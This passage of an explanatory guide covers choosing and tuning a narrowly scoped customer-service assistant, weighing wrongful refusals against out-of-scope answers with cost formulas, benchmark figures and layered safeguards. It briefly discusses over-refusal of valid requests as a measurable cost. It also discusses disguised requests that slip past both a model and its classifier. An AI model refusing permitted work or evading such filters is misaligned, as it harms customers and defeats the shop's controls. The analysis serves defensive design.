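To trace a trade-off curve, a developer changes one setting in steps and keeps everything else fixed. The setting could be the threshold of a data filter, the sparsity penalty before pruning, the score at which a classifier blocks a message, or the privilege level that limits a model's computation. At each step, the developer measures competence and narrowness on the same test requests, then discards any version that scores worse than another on both.

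Suppose the shop puts a topic classifier in front of its assistant. The classifier estimates the chance that a message is out of scope, and the shop's software blocks the message if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The shop tries three thresholds, and also tries a longer system prompt instead of a classifier:

| Version | Valid requests accepted | Out-of-scope requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no classifier | 97% | 60% |
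| Longer prompt, no classifier | 92% | 80% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.9 | 96% | 85% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 93% | 96% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.2 | 84% | 98% |

The shop can discard the longer prompt, because the classifier with a threshold of 0.9 accepts more valid requests and refuses more out-of-scope ones. The other four versions form the trade-off curve.

A curve can also show that a developer is adjusting the wrong setting. Michaud and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty when they specialised Llama in Python. The penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at predicting code. Pruning without the penalty and then retraining seemed more efficient overall.

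The right measure of narrowness depends on how the developer limits the system. A classifier's threshold changes what the assistant answers but not what its model can do, so refusal rates are enough to plot the trade-off. For pruning or filtering, the developer needs to measure how much out-of-scope ability remains once a tester gets past the refusals.

Developers shouldn't apply the discarding rule too literally. In the main English results of *OffTopicEval*, which tests whether assistants keep to their job, Claude Opus 4.1 beats 15 of the other 17 models on both measures, if plain and disguised requests count equally. The rule keeps Claude 3.5 Haiku only because it accepted one more of the 1,050 valid questions than Opus did, although it refused just 43% of out-of-scope requests and Opus refused 95%. A difference of one question is well within the test's error, so a company should treat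 the two models as tied on valid questions and discard Haiku.

An average can also hide a serious failure. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes a small model that judged transcripts on several criteria. On one criterion, it was right 90.6% of the time, but it had answered "pass" in all 53 test cases. A returns assistant that approved every request could score well the same way, so the shop should look at approvals and refusals separately.

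### Three rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to pick the version with the highest combined score, here the harmonic mean of the two rates. This is about 74 without the classifier, and 90, 94 and 90 at thresholds of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so the best choice by this rule is 0.5. A company can use the rule to shortlist models quickly before it knows what its customers will ask, but the score doesn't account for how many requests of each kind arrive or how much harm each mistake does.

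Alternatively, the shop can set a competence floor and choose the narrowest version that meets it. With a floor of 95%, it would choose the threshold of 0.9. Michaud and colleagues set a floor of 97% accuracy and looked for the smallest network that reached it. Rauba and colleagues also set a target accuracy, then minimised the model's average privilege. At a target of 80%, many of their methods for assigning privilege reached similarly low levels, but the methods differed much more at 90% and 95%. A company with a strict floor therefore has more reason to compare several methods.

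A floor is useful when the company can't put a price on the harm it wants to prevent. But it rules out a version that just misses it, however narrow that version is. If the shop measured the 96% on 400 requests, the true rate could be as low as 94% because of test error. The shop would need to test about 1,500 requests to be reasonably confident that the version met the 95% floor.

The third rule is to minimise expected cost, which is

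(wrongful refusals × cost of each) + (out-of-scope answers × cost of each)

Suppose 950 of every 1,000 requests are valid and 50 are out of scope. The shop doesn't need exact costs to use this rule, only a rough idea of how many wrongful refusals would do as much harm as one out-of-scope answer:

| Version | Wrongful refusals | Out-of-scope answers | Cheapest if one out-of-scope answer costs as much as |
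|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no classifier | 28.5 | 20 | fewer than 0.8 wrongful refusals |
| Threshold 0.9 | 38 | 7.5 | 0.8 to 5 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 66.5 | 2 | 5 to 86 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 152 | 1 | more than 86 |

The ranges are wide, so a rough estimate is often enough. If the shop thinks an out-of-scope answer is as bad as anywhere from 10 to 30 wrongful refusals, it should choose 0.5.

Whichever rule the shop uses, it should test the chosen version again on new requests, since that version may have scored well partly by luck.

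### Two models with similar scores

The combined score and the cost rule can give very different results. Lei and colleagues scored Mistral (24B) at 79.96 and Qwen-3 (235B) at 77.77, so a company that relied on the score would choose Mistral. But Mistral accepts only 73.14% of valid requests and refuses 88.18% of out-of-scope ones, while Qwen accepts 99.05% and refuses 64.01%.

For 1,000 requests, of which 950 are valid, 25 are plainly out of scope and 25 are disguised, the expected numbers of mistakes are:

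| | Qwen-3 (235B) | Mistral (24B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 950 × 0.95% = 9 | 950 × 26.86% = 255 | 246 more for Mistral |
| Out-of-scope answers | 50 × 35.99% = 18 | 50 × 11.82% = 6 | 12 fewer for Mistral |

Mistral is the better choice only if one out-of-scope answer costs more than about 20 wrongful refusals do. If each wrongful refusal takes up €2 of staff time, an out-of-scope answer would have to cost more than about €40 on average. Writing a Python script for a user almost certainly costs less than that. Bad medical advice might cost more, even if it rarely leads to a claim. One claim of €50,000 for every 1,000 out-of-scope answers would bring the average to €50.

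The break-even point depends heavily on what customers send. It would fall to about 4 wrongful refusals if 20% of requests were out of scope, and to about 1 if half were, in which case Mistral's higher score would be a fair guide. It would rise to about 93 if out-of-scope requests stayed at 5% but only one in ten of them was disguised, because both models refuse nearly all the undisguised ones. A shop can estimate these proportions from a sample of the messages it receives.

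The shop may also have better options than either model. Claude Opus 4.1 beats both models on each measure. If the shop needs a model it can run itself, it could use Llama-3.3 with the added sentence that points the model back to its system prompt. With that sentence, Llama-3.3 accepts 98.29% of valid requests and refuses about 92% of out-of-scope ones. Per 1,000 requests, it would make 7 more wrongful refusals than Qwen and give 14 fewer out-of-scope answers, so it is better unless an out-of-scope answer is less than about half as bad for the shop as a wrongful refusal.

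The same sentence can work well in one language and badly in another, so a shop that serves customers in several languages needs a separate curve for each. These figures also only count how many requests were accepted, so the shop has to measure for itself how many were handled correctly.

### Combining limits

No single limit covers every kind of failure, so most assistants will need several. It is tempting to estimate their joint strength by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose the assistant's model answers 20% of disguised requests, and a classifier misses 10% of them. Multiplying gives 2%, but this is right only if the two failures are independent. In general,

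chance that both fail = chance that the model fails × chance that the classifier fails on requests the model would answer

A disguise that gets past the model may well get past the classifier too. Out of 1,000 disguised requests, the model would answer 200. If the classifier misses 80 of those, the joint failure rate is 8%, four times the 2% estimate. With these two rates, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The shop can measure it by running both limits on the same requests and counting the ones that get past both. Someone deliberately looking for such requests will succeed more often than the test suggests.

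Repeated attempts in one conversation aren't independent, because a model that has answered one disguised request is often more likely to answer the next.

Extra limits also add wrongful refusals. If the model refuses 3% of valid requests and the classifier blocks 2%, together they turn away between 3% and 5%. The total is lower the more their mistakes overlap.

For better protection, the shop should combine limits that depend on different things. The software that caps refunds at €50 doesn't read the customer's message, so a cleverly disguised request can't change the cap. In the cost rule, the cap reduces the cost of a failure rather than the number of failures.

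Limits can affect each other during training as well. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens made refusal training more precise, whereas removing whole documents made it less precise. Rauba and colleagues argue that adding more and more prompts, filters and rules changes behaviour in hard-to-predict ways, so tightening one rule may not make the whole system narrower.

The shop should therefore begin by limiting the assistant's access to tools, which reduces its competence only slightly if the shop has listed the actions the job needs. It can then add other limits one at a time, test the whole assistant after each one, and remove any that make it less competent without making it narrower.

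### Three ways to build the returns assistant

The cost rule can also compare whole designs. Suppose the shop is choosing between a general model with external limits, a fine-tuned model and a pruned specialist. The comparison below rests on these assumptions, all invented except the token prices:

- The shop gets 120,000 requests a year, of which 114,000 are valid and 6,000 are out of scope.
- All three designs have the same refund cap, tool restrictions and topic classifier.
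- A mistake on a valid request costs €3 in staff time, and an out-of-scope answer costs €10 on average.
- Each request uses 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output.
- The general and fine-tuned models cost the same to run, and the pruned specialist needs a server at €500 a month.

*EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse brain recordings, lists mid-2026 prices for 19 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens. At those prices, and assuming one dollar equals one euro, a request costs 0.72 cents.

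| | General model, external limits | Fine-tuned model | Pruned specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on valid requests | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Out-of-scope requests answered | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Cost of mistakes | €17,100 | €10,260 | €13,680 |
| Cost of out-of-scope answers | €2,400 | €1,200 | €600 |
| Running the model | €864 | €864 | €6,000 |
| Engineering and testing | €5,000 | €12,000 | €30,000 |
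| Total for one year | €25,364 | €24,324 | €50,280 |

The general and fine-tuned models cost about the same overall. The general model would be cheaper if it made mistakes on 4.6% of valid requests instead of 5%, and a test on 1,000 returns couldn't reliably detect that difference. Volume matters more, because on these assumptions fine-tuning saves money only above about 8,700 requests a month. A smaller shop would do better to keep the general model.

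The pruned specialist is the cheapest option only if an out-of-scope answer costs more than about €440 on average. That could be true of a system that gives out dangerous technical information, but it is hard to imagine for a returns desk. Pruning might also make sense for a company that publishes its model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's external limits.

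The price of tokens hardly affects the result. Even GPT-5.5, at $5 for input and $30 for output, would cost €2,880 a year, about a sixth of what the general model's mistakes cost. Published comparisons also show small savings at low volumes. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) reports that its small medical model would cost $72 for 10,000 cases, compared with $110 to $128 for two leading general models, a difference of at most $56 that the paper calls material. The small model that judged transcripts saved $3,480 a month compared with GPT-4o, but that was at 10,000 evaluations a day, 30 times the shop's volume.

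The error rates are therefore the assumptions to check first. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) provides the best evidence that fine-tuning can reduce mistakes in this kind of work. The researchers, who work at Dialpad, a company that handles customer calls, trained more than 200 versions of 13 models on support tasks. On four tasks that used Dialpad's own transcripts, fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.9 to 69.6. The fine-tuned model also beat the proprietary general models they tested, which were not fine-tuned.

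But the same model's score for answering questions from a company's help articles fell from 47.8 to 38.7 after fine-tuning on public tasks, which included only 200 examples of that kind. Written answers are scored by the words they share with a reference answer, so a model can raise its score by copying the house style. A shop might fine-tune a model to sort complaints and leave questions about policy to a general model.

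### What moves the best point

#### Cheaper and better general models

General models have been getting cheaper, although estimates of how fast vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. On the science test, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A shop doesn't need a top-scoring model to handle ordinary returns, so it may have benefited less than the main estimate suggests.

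In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and didn't fall in the last six months of that period. The data didn't establish that the price of a completed task fell.

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Estimates that show prices falling very fast usually track the cheapest model that meets a fixed standard, whereas Zhu's index covers models across the market. The prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, so a shop gets most of the saving by testing newer models and switching to them.

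In the returns example, even a tenfold fall in token prices would save less than €800 a year. Cutting the general model's mistakes from 5% to 3% of valid requests would save €6,840, and fine-tuning would no longer be worthwhile.

Companies face commercial pressure to use general models. A large supplier spreads the cost of each improvement over all its customers, while the owner of a specialist model must pay for improvements alone. Breadth can also bring in sales. A rival whose returns assistant recommends a replacement jumper may sell one, while a shop that limits its assistant to returns gives up that income.

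A company can choose a general model that is also well controlled. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. When models are this close, a company can pick the one that stays in scope best and lose very little competence.

At very high volumes, the pressure can run the other way. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, reports that an 8-billion-weight model trained to choose among more than 10,000 software tools beat a general model with 402 billion. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) describes the economics for vision models: a company pays to train a small specialist for each site, then recovers the money because each use is cheaper. The number of requests needed to break even is

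specialist's extra fixed cost ÷ saving per request

If the shop's pruned specialist cost nothing to run, it would save 0.72 cents per request. If maintenance cost €30,000 a year, the shop would need about 4.2 million requests a year to break even, 35 times what it gets.

#### Upkeep and a wider scope

A specialised model also becomes more expensive when the job changes. Suppose the shop wants its fine-tuned assistant to handle warranty claims and, later, delayed deliveries. Training the existing model on each new job in turn can destroy what it learnt earlier. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to recognise what customers wanted, then to answer questions, summarise conversations and respond in chat. By the end, its score on the first task had fallen from 99.5 to 25.9.

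LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed, kept the score at 78.6. Training one model on all four tasks together gave 97.7. The shop should therefore keep its old training examples, retrain on everything when it adds a job, and test the old jobs as well as the new one. Alternatively, it could add a separate specialist for warranty claims, as long as its software reliably sends each request to the right model. Routing matters because a specialist can do poorly on other tasks. The one trained on chat responses scored 42.3 on its own task but only 14.4 on summaries.

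Laskar and colleagues also tried averaging a specialist's weights with those of the model it came from. In Qwen3.5-9B, an equal mixture raised the specialists' scores by 1.7 points on their own tasks and by 16.3 points on the other support tasks. This is useful for a company that expects its product to grow. A company that wants a narrow model should be more careful, because averaging may also restore abilities the company meant to leave out, and the experiment didn't test tasks outside customer support.

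A general model with external limits is easier to extend, since the shop can revise the scope, permissions and classifier without retraining the model. A pruned specialist is the hardest to extend, because the new job may need an ability the shop has deleted. If the shop expects to add jobs within a year or two, it should estimate the cost of rebuilding before it prunes.

#### Who bears the harm

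The result of the cost rule depends on whose costs it includes. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the shop €2 and the customer €10 in time and trouble, while an out-of-scope answer costs the shop €5 and the customer €300 on average, mainly because of a few cases of bad medical advice. If the shop counts only its own costs, an out-of-scope answer is as bad as 2.5 wrongful refusals, and the shop should choose Qwen over Mistral. If it also counts the customer's costs, an out-of-scope answer is as bad as about 25 wrongful refusals, which is just enough to favour Mistral.

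A shop that counts only its own costs may treat some wrongful refusals as a gain, because it keeps the customer's money. Legal liability can correct part of this by shifting the cost back to the company. Lei and colleagues mention Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a fare. A narrower scope wouldn't have prevented that mistake, since answering the question was part of the chatbot's job, but the case shows that a company can't always leave its customers to pay for its assistant's mistakes. The shop should record its customers' costs as well as its own, and have someone outside the sales team approve how much weight each gets.

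### When to test again

When the costs change but the assistant doesn't, the shop can reuse its existing test results. For example, if the share of out-of-scope or disguised requests rises, it can put the new numbers into the cost formula. It could update the formula every month from a sample of messages, and also whenever staff costs or legal duties change.

Other changes make the old test results unreliable. The shop should retest the whole assistant whenever it adds a language or changes the scope, prompt, tools, training data or classifier, and whenever its supplier updates the model. It should also retest after any serious incident, using new requests that resemble the one that got through.

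The shop should compare designs again when a new general model is clearly better or cheaper, or when the shop's volume nears a break-even point. In the returns example, it would compare again if monthly requests fell towards 8,700 or if a new general model clearly made mistakes on fewer than 4.7% of valid requests. Since small differences are hard to measure, it should switch only when the expected saving exceeds both the test error and the cost of switching.
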